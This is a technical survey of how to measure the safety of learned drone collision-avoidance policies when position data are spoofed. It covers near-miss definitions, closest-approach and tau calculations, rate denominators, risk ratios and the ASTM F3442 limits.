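# Measuring the safety of learned multi-agent collision avoidance under sensor spoofing

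## Learned collision avoidance and how spoofing reaches it

Collision avoidance means keeping moving vehicles from hitting one another. In aviation, people and hand-written rules have done most of it so far. A newer approach gives part of the job to a learned policy. This is a controller, usually a neural network, that has learned through practice in a simulator to choose an aircraft's next action based on what the aircraft observes. Researchers have trained such policies for drones, crewed aircraft, road vehicles and mobile robots. Studies that expose these policies to falsified position data mostly involve small drones, usually in simulation.

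A learned collision avoidance policy needs to know where the other aircraft are, and it usually has to rely on data it cannot verify. Spoofing means supplying false but plausible sensor or broadcast data. It can cause two aircraft to fly towards each other while all the data their controllers receive indicate that they are safe.

### The layers that keep aircraft apart

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, follows international practice in dividing collision prevention into three layers. The first is strategic conflict management, in which designers lay out the airspace so that routes stay apart and planners limit the flow of traffic. The second is separation provision, also called tactical separation, in which someone changes an aircraft's course, height or speed during the flight to keep it a prescribed distance from others. The third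 is collision avoidance, which is for cases in which the first two have failed.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the last layer as most active in the final minute before a collision. On airliners, this layer consists of TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. TCAS projects both flight paths forward and tells the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS X chooses its advice using a policy that engineers computed in advance. Katz and colleagues call the aircraft under control the "ownship" and the one it must avoid the "intruder", and drone researchers use the same terms.

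The learned policies for small drones mostly belong to the middle layer. They adjust speed along a fixed route, some way ahead of the conflict. They act early because, according to Katz and colleagues, studies found that speed changes help little in the last moments before a collision and more when made earlier. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026), TCAS or ACAS X intervenes if the speed advice fails. The descriptions of the drone simulations discussed below include no such backstop, although a version of ACAS X for small drones exists. A near miss in those simulations is therefore a failure of the middle layer alone.

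One reason to train a network is that the tables in ACAS X's computed policy cover only one intruder at a time. In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Roux, Perotto and Picard tested six ways of extending the table for uncrewed aircraft to several intruders. They placed two to eight aircraft on a circle, pointed them all at the centre and ran 50,000 random simulations for each combination. With two aircraft, there were no near misses. With more, every method produced some. The officially specified method, which adds up the costs over all intruders, deteriorated quickly beyond three aircraft and ended up worse than random manoeuvring. Sending every aircraft to the same point is a harsh test, and although the experiment shows a weakness of the tables, it doesn't show that a network does better.

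### One decision of a learned policy

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Delivery drones fly along fixed routes of about 10 km that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone builds an observation with one row for itself and one for each of up to five intruders within 500 m. Each row holds six numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action. The network turns these rows into probabilities for three actions (slow down, hold speed or speed up), and the drone samples one. The flight controller then carries out that action. Each speed change is 2.57 m/s (5 knots).

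The network learned its probabilities from a reward, a score that the simulator computes after every step. An intruder more than 500 m away adds no penalty. Inside 500 m the penalty grows linearly as the intruder gets closer, to 0.06 at 200 m and 0.08 just outside 100 m. At 100 m or less, which this study counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the simulator subtracts a further 1 point, so the penalty just inside that boundary is more than thirteen times the penalty just outside it. A very small penalty also discourages needless changes of speed.

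Training then gradually shifts the probabilities towards actions that led to better scores than expected. Later penalties also count, discounted by 1% per step, so a near miss 70 seconds ahead weighs about half as much as one happening now. The policy therefore learns to slow down before anything goes wrong.

A reward based only on separation distance works poorly, because a drone can avoid many conflicts by hardly moving. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore add a bonus for arriving, a small penalty for every step in the air, and penalties for abrupt changes and for speeds near the permitted limits.

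This procedure penalizes near misses during training but does not forbid them. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, likewise note that their own policy's safe behaviour comes from reward shaping and that no explicit constraint enforces it. Engineers cannot determine such a policy's safety by reading its code, so they have to measure it.

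### Many drones, one policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, here a shared airspace, and each one's result depends on what the others do. This makes learning harder because, as Roux and colleagues point out, the best action at one stage of training may be a poor one at the next, after the other agents have changed their behaviour. Each aircraft also observes only the airspace around it.

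A common remedy is to let all drones run copies of a single network. Zongo and colleagues do this by pooling flight data from all agents into one batch, which they use to update one set of parameters. Zongo and Wei simulate about 65 aircraft in the same kind of airspace, so each episode provides data from about 65 flights. After training, each drone applies the network to its own observation, in which it is the ownship and every other drone is an intruder, so no central computer is needed. This arrangement is usually called centralized training with decentralized execution.

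Sharing one network suits a fleet of identical drones under one owner. Sharifi and colleagues train one network per company because they expect competing delivery companies to pool experience within their own fleets and keep their policies secret from each other. Sharing a network also weakens security, because any false observation that fools one drone will fool every other drone in the fleet in the same situation.

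### From the satellite to the neighbour's controller

An intruder drone finds its position with a satellite navigation receiver, which uses signals from several satellites. GNSS is the general name for such systems, and GPS is the American one. Onboard software usually combines the receiver's result with data from inertial sensors, which measure the drone's own motion. The drone then broadcasts its position by radio, and its neighbours copy the numbers they receive into their observations.

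For small drones in the United States, the message is Remote ID. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires it to include an identity, the position and altitude of both the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time of the measurement and the emergency status (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026, *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*). The message is neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a receiver has no built-in way to check who sent it or whether its content is true.

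Larger aircraft broadcast similar data through a system called ADS-B, which also relies on satellite navigation and whose reports can also be forged. But airliners have a safeguard that the drones lack. Katz and colleagues explain that a collision avoidance system must validate an ADS-B report before using it, by sending a radio query to the other aircraft's transponder. The time the reply takes gives the distance independently of the ADS-B report.

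False data can enter the drones' chain at two points. An attacker may deceive a drone's satellite receiver, so that the drone gets its own position wrong and broadcasts the error to all its neighbours. Zongo and colleagues stress that in this case every row of the observation, including the ownship's, may be false at once, with errors that share a common source. Alternatively, the attacker may leave the receivers alone and transmit a false Remote ID message. Webb and colleagues study a real aircraft that broadcasts a false position. Their conventional planner puts a penalty zone around each neighbour's reported position. If the report is false, the zone surrounds empty air, and the planner treats the space where the aircraft is actually flying as free.

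Spoofing may not affect a drone's heading, since the drone can get it from a magnetometer and inertial sensors. Zongo and Wei assume for this reason that headings are always correct. In another study from the same laboratory, Zongo and colleagues assume an attacker can introduce a heading error of up to 5 degrees.

### Spoofing, jamming and ordinary error

Jamming drowns out a signal so that no usable data arrive. This is serious but noticeable, because a missing position can trigger a fallback. Spoofing changes the content of the data without interrupting the stream. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a case of each from 2022. It attributes interference around the Dallas airport, which delayed more than 230 departures, to spoofing, and a navigation disruption at Denver to jamming.

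Positions can also be wrong without an attacker. In cities, satellite signals bounce off buildings and take a longer path to the receiver. Zongo and colleagues cite errors of 10 to 60 m from this effect, known as multipath. Buildings may also block the signal altogether, which has much the same effect on the drone as jamming.

A multipath error can be as large as a spoofed one, but its direction depends on the buildings, so it may place an intruder too near or too far away. An attacker can consistently choose the direction that hides the danger. A test with random 60 m errors is therefore much milder than one with 60 m errors in a direction chosen by an attacker.

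Other sensors would help because they measure the intruder directly instead of relying on what it reports. Radar measures distance from the echo of a radio pulse and works in darkness and bad weather. Cameras weigh little and show what kind of object is there, but glare, fog and poor light degrade the picture. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives a detailed shape. All three can still be attacked. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists false echoes for radar and lidar, and printed patches that hide an aircraft from a camera's recognition software.

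Many small drones carry no such equipment, as Webb and colleagues note. Long-range operations are somewhat better equipped. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* summarises a GAO review of flights beyond the operator's sight, which found that most approved operations rely heavily on ADS-B and often add cameras, acoustic sensors or ground radar, which increase weight and complexity. US rules may increase the reliance on broadcasts. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the FAA's August 2025 proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones.

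### Two drones at a crossing

In a simple example, drones A and B fly at 20 m/s, the cruise speed in the studies by Zongo and his co-authors, towards the same crossing point on routes at right angles. If neither changes speed, their smallest separation is |a − b|/√2, where a and b are their distances from the crossing point at the same moment. To keep the protected distance of 100 m, one drone needs a lead of 141 m, or about seven seconds.

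In the first case, A and B are each 354 m from the crossing. They are 500 m apart, just within detection range, and will collide in less than 18 seconds at their current speeds. If A follows three slow-down commands in a row while B holds its speed, they pass about 110 m apart. With two commands, they pass only 71 m apart. If both slow down equally, they still collide, but later.

If A leads by 85 m and neither drone changes course, they will pass 60 m apart, well inside the protected distance. An attacker who shifts B's reported position back along its route by 60 m, the upper end of the multipath range, increases the apparent lead to 145 m and the apparent separation to 103 m. The same error in the forward direction would reduce the apparent separation to 18 m, giving the drones a strong reason to react.

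The outcome depends largely on whether the attacker has falsified only B's broadcast or deceived B's satellite receiver. If only the broadcast is false, A's controller receives a position that makes the pass look harmless, but B still has its own correct position and receives A's. B's observation therefore shows a pass at 60 m, and B can slow down. If the attacker has deceived B's receiver, both observations show 103 m, so neither policy is likely to react, and the drones pass at 60 m.

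Researchers call the actual positions and movements the true state, and what the controller receives the observed state. Zongo and colleagues have their policy act on the observed state but have the simulator compute the reward from the true state, because collisions happen regardless of what the drone perceives. They also assume that a deceived drone stays on its route and only chooses the wrong speed. A real drone that steers by a false position could also leave its route.

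Safety measurements must also distinguish the drones' true positions from their broadcast positions. An evaluator who computed distances from the broadcasts would log the last encounter as a pass at 103 m and count no violation. A more effective attack would make such a log look even better. A simulator has every drone's true position, so it can easily record both states side by side. In a flight test, the evaluator needs a second source for the true positions, such as ground radar, that the attack does not affect.

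## Deciding what counts as a near miss

After a simulator records each drone's true position, evaluators must decide what distance counts as too close. The definitions in use range from physical contact to a distance of more than 9 km. A policy can look almost perfect under one definition and poor under another, so a safety figure means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Counting physical collisions is a poor way to measure safety. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues give two reasons in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Collisions are rare, so even a large set of simulations yields few of them. Many simulators also treat an aircraft as a moving point, and two points hardly ever meet exactly. Safety engineers therefore count near misses, which are defined more broadly and happen more often, and assume that fewer near misses will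 mean fewer collisions.

### Closest approach

Most definitions depend on the moment when two aircraft are nearest to each other. Let p be the position of drone B relative to drone A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. If both hold their speed and direction, the time until closest approach is

t* = −(p · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that moment is

d* = |p + v t*|

The dot product p · v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. A negative t* means the drones are already moving apart. If they have the same velocity, v is zero and the distance between them stays constant.

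Suppose A flies east and B flies north at the same height, both at 20 m/s, towards the point where their routes cross. A has 200 m to go and B has 313 m. Then p = (200, −313) and v = (−20, 20), so t* is 12.8 seconds and d* is 80 m.

Drones that change speed on the way will not keep to this forecast, so an evaluator instead takes the smallest distance in the finished record. A record with one entry per second can miss the true minimum. When two drones meet head-on at 20 m/s each, one crosses a circle of 15 m radius around the other in three-quarters of a second, and the record may never show it inside. Weinert and colleagues accept interpolation between entries as a fix, which can be done by applying the two formulas to each one-second step.

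### The near mid-air collision

In crewed aviation, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) usually means that two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically at the same time. Much of this definition is convention, as the history traced by Weinert and colleagues shows. A study group in 1968 used 500 ft in any direction, and the FAA still uses that version for incident reports. Papers from the early 1970s used distances between 250 ft and about 1,500 ft. The current limits, which form a cylinder, come from a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People who worked on TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that aircraft size was a main consideration and the coarse steps of altimeter readings a minor one. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for making the horizontal limit five times the vertical one.

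Drones are much smaller than airliners, and the 2026 drone studies set their own limits. Zongo and Wei count an NMAC when two drones pass within 100 m horizontally, as do Zongo and colleagues. Webb and colleagues use 50 m because their drones fly at up to 8 m/s and they want at least three seconds between two drones heading straight for each other, which gives 48 m. For drones cruising at 20 m/s, as in the other two studies, the same rule would give 120 m. The two limits therefore differ less in seconds than in metres, but NMAC counts based on them still can't be compared.

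Some abstracts make this harder by using the word "collision". Zongo and colleagues claim near-zero "collision rates" in their abstract with up to 35% of observations falsified, but their experiments count passes within 100 m. Zongo and Wei's abstract says that learned policies in general achieve near-zero "collision rates", but gives its own result in near mid-air collisions. Readers who take the word literally may compare these rates with accident statistics and be wrong by a large, unknown factor.

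### A near miss scaled to drones

Weinert and colleagues proposed a drone equivalent of the NMAC in a 2020 preprint. They argue that the 500 ft cylinder is too large for two small drones because it overstates the risk of collision. They kept the old definition's assumption that at most about one NMAC in ten is a collision, which can apply to aircraft of any size, and looked for the smallest cylinder that satisfies it.

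The definition of a near miss starts from the size of the aircraft. It covers only drones with a wingspan of 25 ft (7.6 m) or less, which included 1,725 of the 2,438 active models in an industry database. Two of the largest have a combined wingspan of 50 ft (15 m), so the researchers considered no smaller horizontal limit. They set the vertical minimum at 15 ft (4.6 m) by similar reasoning about the height of the aircraft, including when they bank.

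The second step was to calculate how often a pass inside this cylinder would be a collision, by sampling the sizes of the aircraft and the distances by which they missed each other. A pass counted as a collision when the horizontal miss was smaller than the average of the two wingspans and the vertical miss was smaller than the average of the two heights. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If wingspans are spread evenly between 1 and 25 ft, they average 13 ft, and a horizontal miss equally likely to be anything up to 50 ft is smaller than this 26% of the time. If heights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 12 ft, they average 6.25 ft, and a vertical miss equally likely to be anything up to 15 ft is smaller than this 42% of the time. Both happen in about 11% of passes.

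The result depends on the size of the drones flying. If most are small, as the authors believe, the collision share falls below 10% and the cylinder of 50 by 15 ft is large enough. If most are near the 25 ft limit, the cylinder is too small, and the authors suggest 50 by 20 ft or 75 by 15 ft instead. They also recommend that future work reassess the 10% threshold, because it is based on what the aviation community has accepted in the past and nobody measured it for drones.

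### Wider boundaries and earlier warnings

An NMAC count leaves out encounters that almost became NMACs, so researchers also define larger boundaries. Aziz and Wei use three levels. A conflict is a forecast that two aircraft will come too close within a set time if they carry on as they are. A loss of separation means that they have come too close, and an NMAC is the most severe level. Aziz and Wei's default limit for loss of separation is 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), a distance familiar from air traffic control. On the 10 km delivery routes that Zongo and colleagues simulate, nearly every drone would breach that limit all the time. Zongo and colleagues instead use the term for distances between 100 m and 500 m.

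US flight rules require pilots to pass "well clear" of other aircraft without saying how far that is. Pilots can use their judgement, but an automated system needs a numerical definition. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, proposed setting the boundary where the risk of an NMAC becomes unacceptable. They simulated ten million pairs of aircraft that took no avoiding action. An intruder at the same height and 4,000 ft straight ahead had a 10% chance of coming within NMAC distance. The risk was 5% at about 8,000 ft ahead and at a much shorter distance behind, so distance alone is a poor measure of the risk.

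Time describes it better, because a fast intruder is dangerous from further away. The usual measure is tau, the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which it is shrinking:

τ = −r / ṙ

Here r is the distance between the aircraft and ṙ is its rate of change, which is negative while they approach each other. In the example above, r is 371 m and is shrinking at 27.6 m/s, so tau is 13.4 seconds, slightly more than the true 12.8 seconds to closest approach.

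Tau fails when aircraft close slowly. Two drones that fly side by side 100 m apart and drift together at 0.5 m/s have a tau of 200 seconds, yet a sudden turn by either could bring them together in a few seconds. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, a NASA analysis of how often aircraft meet, describes the remedy used in TCAS. Modified tau adds a fixed distance D around the aircraft. Outside D it is

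τ_mod = −(r² − D²) / (r ṙ)

and inside D it is zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing. Aircraft that approach fast but will miss each other by a wide margin then cause the opposite problem, a short modified tau without any danger. TCAS therefore also checks the predicted miss distance.

The 2017 well clear standard for large drones that meet crewed aircraft combines limits on distance and time. As Chen, Gill and colleagues explain in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, a loss of well clear occurs when three values fall below their limits at once: 4,000 ft for the predicted horizontal miss, 450 ft for the current height difference and 35 seconds for modified tau. They used two million simulated encounters to test four smaller boundaries for intruders without transponders. All four gave comparable safety, but they preferred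 the one with no time limit, 2,200 ft by 450 ft, because of how its alerts behaved.

Road safety researchers use a measure similar to tau called time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 m behind a truck and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of three seconds. The measure suits traffic in a lane, where a vehicle closing on the one ahead is usually on a collision course. It doesn't capture the risk of following very closely at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing.

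Tests of mobile robots mostly count physical contact, which is practical because a simulated robot has a body and collides often enough to measure. The collision rate is the share of runs in which the robot touches a person or an obstacle. The success rate is the share in which it reaches its goal in time without touching either. Evaluators need both figures because a robot that succeeds in 90% of runs may have collided in the other 10%, or stood still until time ran out.

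### One pass, many verdicts

The table applies these definitions to the example, in which two drones pass 80 m apart at the same height. The two well clear standards were written for encounters with crewed aircraft and appear only for comparison.

| Event | Limit | Does the 80 m pass count? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical collision, also used for robots | Contact | No |
| Drone NMAC proposed by Weinert and colleagues | 50 ft (15 m) horizontally and 15 ft (4.6 m) vertically | No |
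| NMAC in Webb and colleagues | 50 m | No |
| Time to collision, with an illustrative limit | 3 seconds | No; distance divided by closing speed never drops below 5.7 seconds |
| NMAC in Zongo and colleagues | 100 m horizontally | Yes |
| NMAC in crewed aviation | 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically | Yes |
| Loss of separation in Zongo and colleagues | 500 m | Yes |
| Loss of well clear preferred by Chen and colleagues | 2,200 ft (671 m) and 450 ft (137 m) | Yes |
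| Loss of well clear, 2017 standard | 4,000 ft (1,219 m), 450 ft (137 m) and 35 seconds | Yes, from 64 seconds before the pass |
| Loss of separation in Aziz and Wei | 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | Yes |

The drones first breach the 2017 standard when they are still 1.8 km apart. The drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate ignore each other beyond 500 m, so they would breach the standard before their policies could react.

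The choice of limit also greatly changes the number of near misses counted. Weinert and colleagues simulated about 300,000 encounters between small drones with no avoidance system. Under the definition from crewed aviation, 76.8% of these encounters contained an NMAC, compared with 9.1% under the proposed drone definition.

No single boundary is right for every purpose. A wide boundary produces many events, so a modest number of runs can show a difference between two policies, but many of those events are harmless. A narrow one counts mostly events that came close to a collision, but it needs far more runs. An evaluator who has stored the distances should report results for several boundaries, since this requires no extra runs and lets readers compare the results with other studies.

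### From near miss to collision

The expected number of collisions is the number of NMACs multiplied by the probability that an NMAC is a collision. For crewed aircraft, the traditional value of that probability is 10%. Weinert and colleagues report that Kochenderfer, Griffith and Olszta obtained a lower figure in 2010 using detailed outlines of aircraft.

Neither value applies to a 100 m limit for drones. Weinert and colleagues report that in January 2020 every drone from DJI, the dominant manufacturer, spanned less than 10 ft (3 m). Two such drones at the same height touch only if their centres pass within about 3 m of each other. If they cross at random, all passing distances up to 100 m are equally likely, so about 3% of passes within 100 m would be collisions. Differences in height would lower that share.

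Estimating collision risk from near mid-air collisions (NMACs) depends on aircraft meeting at random. Weibel and colleagues explicitly assume this, and also that the risk of collision after an NMAC is the same in all situations. These assumptions are reasonable for pilots who haven't seen each other, but an attacker can break them. If false positions steer drones together so precisely that every near miss falls within 15 m instead of being spread over 100 m, the share of near misses that end in collision rises from 3% to 20%. Collisions could therefore increase almost sevenfold while the number of NMACs stays the same.

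An NMAC count can also overstate the risk of collision. An attack that hides an intruder by shifting its reported position 60 m might produce many passes at around 60 m and few at 3 m. A learned policy changes the distribution of miss distances even without an attack. The reward in Zongo and colleagues' training drops sharply at 100 m, so the policy gains much more from keeping drones just outside that line than from turning a 10 m pass into a 90 m pass. Evaluators therefore shouldn't estimate collisions by multiplying an NMAC count by a percentage taken from another setting. It is safer to examine the miss distances inside the 100 m circle under each attack and count separately those small enough for contact.

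### Averages and the dangerous tail

Many studies report the average minimum separation alongside the NMAC count. This average mostly describes the encounters in which nothing went wrong, so it can be high even when NMACs are frequent. Across the attack strengths they tested, Zongo and Wei report an average of 250 m for their unprotected policy, which is two and a half times the protected distance. But the same policy had 0.24 NMACs per episode, or about one every four episodes.

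Two sets of episodes can have the same average closest pass and the same number of NMACs per episode even if drones come much closer to colliding in one of them. Suppose each set has 100 episodes. In the first, the closest pass is 310 m in 76 episodes and 60 m in the other 24, so the average is 250 m. In the second, it is 327 m in 76 episodes and 5 m in the other 24, so the average is again about 250 m. If each of the 24 bad episodes has one NMAC, both sets also have 0.24 NMACs per episode, although drones almost touched 24 times in the second set.

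A low quantile does reveal it. The 5th percentile, the distance that only 5% of closest passes fall below, is 60 m in the first case and 5 m in the second. But extreme quantiles need many runs, because with 100 episodes the 1st percentile depends on one or two of them. Quantiles also depend on which passes are listed. If an evaluator lists every pair of drones that came within 2 km of each other, harmless pairs push the 5th percentile up. Evaluators should list either one closest pass per episode or all pairs that came within a stated distance, such as 500 m, and report which they chose.

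The severity of a near miss depends on more than distance. Kallinen, Barry and McFadyen (2023), in *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories*, note that air traffic organisations usually report risk as a count of events such as losses of separation. Many also have experts grade each event, typically from A to D, using the closing speed, the share of the required separation that was lost, the time to closest approach and the safeguards that failed. They consider this grading too slow and subjective for thousands of events, and propose calculating a collision probability for each encounter from the recorded paths, the uncertainty in position and the time a controller needs to step in.

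They also point out that the closest approach describes only one moment of an encounter. In the 80 m crossing above, the drones are within 100 m of each other for about four seconds. A drone that follows another at 80 m for two minutes has the same minimum separation, but an error at any time in those two minutes could cause a collision. Aziz and Wei therefore compare policies by how long losses of separation last as well as by how often NMACs occur. Practical measures for drones under attack would be the number of passes within 100, 50 and 15 m, the 1st and 5th percentiles of the closest approach, and the closing speed and duration of each breach.

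### Scoring on true positions

All of these measures assume that the evaluator knows where the aircraft were, so every count should use true positions, as the reward in Zongo and colleagues' training does. The simulation should include errors in what a controller perceives, because they change how the drones fly, but the definition of a near miss should not allow for them. Weinert and colleagues take this view of their own proposed cylinder, which they did not enlarge to allow for sensor error.

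Webb and colleagues separately count passes between honest drones, passes between an honest drone and the true position of the spoofing aircraft, and entries into a zone where their software estimates the spoofer to be. Only the first two are near misses. The third measures whether drones stay out of the estimated zone, which contained the real spoofer between 48% and 89% of the time, depending on the number of drones.

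Outside a simulator, aircraft broadcasts are a cheap and plentiful source of data for counting near misses, but they are reliable only if the messages are genuine. Kallinen and colleagues see no risk in using them for analysis, since they are more accurate than radar and each message includes figures for its own uncertainty. However, an attacker who forges a position can forge those figures too. Spoofed broadcasts can hide real near misses or add false ones to an operator's count, involving aircraft that were never there. In either case, the attacker has falsified the safety statistics along with the controllers' data, so a trend in the statistics is not reliable evidence about the traffic.

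Narrow limits make independent measurement harder even without an attacker. Multipath errors alone can reach 60 m, four times the 15 m radius of the proposed drone NMAC. A city-wide log of broadcasts might give a rough count of passes within 150 m, but it can't show which came within 15 m. To count those, an evaluator needs a tracking system accurate to a few metres.

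## Turning near-miss counts into comparable rates

After settling which distance counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), an evaluator can count NMACs. To compare that count with another study's or with a safety target, the evaluator must divide it by some amount of flying. Four denominators are common, and the resulting rates measure different things.

Most of the drone studies report NMACs per episode. This rate is useful for comparing policies only within the same simulated scenario, because longer episodes or more drones create more chances for an NMAC. An operator can use NMACs per flight to estimate how likely one delivery is to involve a near miss, though this rate rises with route length.

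NMACs per flight hour put short and long flights on the same scale, but a policy can lower this rate by making drones fly slowly. If drones take twice as long over the same routes and have just as many NMACs, the hourly rate halves, although each flight is as risky as before. Zongo and Wei note that their defence against spoofing makes drones slow down earlier and more often, which can lengthen flights. Evaluators should therefore also report NMACs per flight.

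The number of NMACs per encounter measures how well avoidance works once two aircraft come close, regardless of how often that happens. Deciding when an encounter begins is difficult. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), a standard for small drones that must avoid crewed aircraft, defines an encounter only as an event associated with the presence of an intruder. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (2022), Serres, Gill and colleagues counted an encounter near an airport whenever two aircraft were within 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) horizontally and 2,000 ft (610 m) vertically. In one version of their encounter sets, between 3.6% and 8.7% of encounters were NMACs, depending on the class of drone. In the main set used for ASSURE's *A65* (2024), a study from a university alliance funded by the FAA, 27% of encounters ended in an NMAC when nobody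 took avoiding action. These rates differ mostly because the teams built their encounters differently, and the gap doesn't show that one airspace is more dangerous than another.

The last two denominators are connected:

NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of an NMAC in an encounter

The formula works only if both factors use the same definition of an encounter. Serres and colleagues left their results unnormalised because no such definition had been agreed yet.

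### From episodes to flight hours

Most drone studies don't report flight hours, but a reader can often estimate them. Zongo and Wei simulate about 65 drones per episode on routes of about 10 km, with a cruise speed of 20 m/s. Each flight therefore takes about 500 seconds, and an episode totals roughly 9 flight hours. The table converts three of their figures. R is the study's measure of attack strength, the fraction of the largest allowed error that the attacker applies.

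| Result | NMACs per episode | Per flight (estimate) | Per 1,000 flight hours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result with their defence | 0.01 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 |
| No defence, no attack (R = 0) | 0.02 | 1 in 3,250 | 2 |
| No defence, full attack (R = 1) | 0.67 | 1 in 97 | 74 |

These are estimates because the drones can fly at between 7.5 and 36 m/s, and some may still be in the air when an episode ends. At an average of 15 m/s, an episode would contain 12 flight hours, and the hourly rates would fall by a quarter.

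The conversion also shows how small the test was. Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting, or about 900 flight hours. A result of 0.01 per episode means one NMAC in 100 episodes, the lowest nonzero result possible.

### One breach or many

The numerator needs a rule too. Suppose drone A crosses in front of drone B and is within 100 m of it for 4 seconds. Drone C follows A at about 100 m and drifts inside that distance three times, for 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Four reasonable rules give four totals:

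| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Each pair of drones counts once | 2 |
| Each separate breach counts once | 4 |
| Each second inside 100 m counts once | 64 |
| Each drone logs its own seconds, and the evaluator adds the logs | 128 |

The last rule is easy to apply by accident. The reward that Zongo and colleagues use in training penalises both drones for every second of an NMAC, so an evaluator who counts the penalties gets twice the number of seconds spent in NMAC.

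Merging routes make the difference larger. If two drones join the same route 4 seconds apart at 20 m/s, they fly 80 m apart until one of them changes speed or leaves. That could be counted as one breach or as several hundred seconds of breach. Neither Zongo and Wei nor Zongo and colleagues state which rule they use, so comparisons between their totals and anyone else's could be off by a large factor.

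Counting each separate breach once is the most useful rule for a headline rate, but it needs a safeguard against repeated counts from pairs that hover around the limit, such as A and C. The evaluator can require a pair to move well apart, say to 150 m, before counting a new breach.

### The risk ratio

Even a carefully calculated rate mixes the quality of the avoidance system with the difficulty of the traffic. Aviation engineers separate the two by running the same encounters twice, once with the system and once without it. The risk ratio is

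RR = P(NMAC | encounter, with the system) / P(NMAC | encounter, without the system)

where P(NMAC | encounter) is the probability of an NMAC given that an encounter occurs. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means that it adds risk. Because both runs use the same encounters, their number cancels out, and the ratio is simply the NMACs with the system divided by the NMACs without it.

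The loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR) has the same form but counts breaches of the wider well clear boundary. ASTM uses it alongside the risk ratio to ensure that some of the avoidance happens early. A system that swerved only at the last moment might achieve a low risk ratio, but its LR would be close to 1.

The risk ratio combines two kinds of failure that Serres and colleagues separate. An unresolved NMAC happens both with and without the system, while an induced NMAC happens only with it. In the following invented example, two systems face the same 1,000 encounters.

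| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without avoidance | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, prevented | 80 | 95 |
| Of these, unresolved | 20 | 5 |
| Induced | 0 | 15 |
| NMACs with the system | 20 | 20 |
| Risk ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The systems would behave very differently in calmer traffic, although they look equal here. Suppose planners rearrange the routes so that only 10 of 1,000 encounters would become NMACs without avoidance. If X still prevents 80% of them, 2 remain and its ratio stays at 0.20. Y prevents 95% of them but also turns 1 in 60 of the 990 safe encounters into an NMAC. The result is about 17 NMACs instead of 10, a ratio of 1.7.

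Serres and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of larger drones. In encounters where air traffic control had already been keeping the aircraft apart, most of the remaining risk was induced, but the induced share was much smaller without a controller. They suggest this is because the controlled encounters involved faster intruders, which were harder to avoid, and because a manoeuvre could do more harm when the aircraft were already set to miss each other.

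Making this split for learned policies takes some care. In an episode with 65 drones, one early change of speed alters which drones meet later, so many encounters in one run have no counterpart in the other. The total ratio is still meaningful, but comparing the two full runs doesn't give a meaningful split. To get one, an evaluator can save the state of the traffic shortly before each encounter and replay that short stretch with and without avoidance.

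### What the standard for small drones requires

The 2023 edition of the ASTM standard, known as F3442, turns these ratios into limits. It covers drones with a maximum dimension of 25 ft (7.6 m) and a speed below 100 knots. The limits depend on the intruder's equipment:

| Intruder | Highest permitted risk ratio | Highest permitted loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
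| Has only a transponder, or neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The standard keeps the NMAC limits of crewed aviation (500 ft by 100 ft), and its well clear boundary extends 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft above and below. The developer must show compliance using encounters that represent the airspace where the drone will fly. ASTM warns that the ratio is uninformative where encounters are so rare that the denominator is close to zero.

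These limits can't be applied unchanged to learned policies for drone traffic. The standard covers only crewed intruders and leaves encounters between drones to future work. Its ratios also apply only to normal operation, with sensors performing as specified. Failures have separate limits. For example, undetected hardware and software faults must cause dangerously misleading information less than once per 1,000 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 10,000 in medium-risk airspace. An hourly limit suits random faults, but an attacker can choose the time and place, so a long record of flying without an attack is weak evidence about the next hour.

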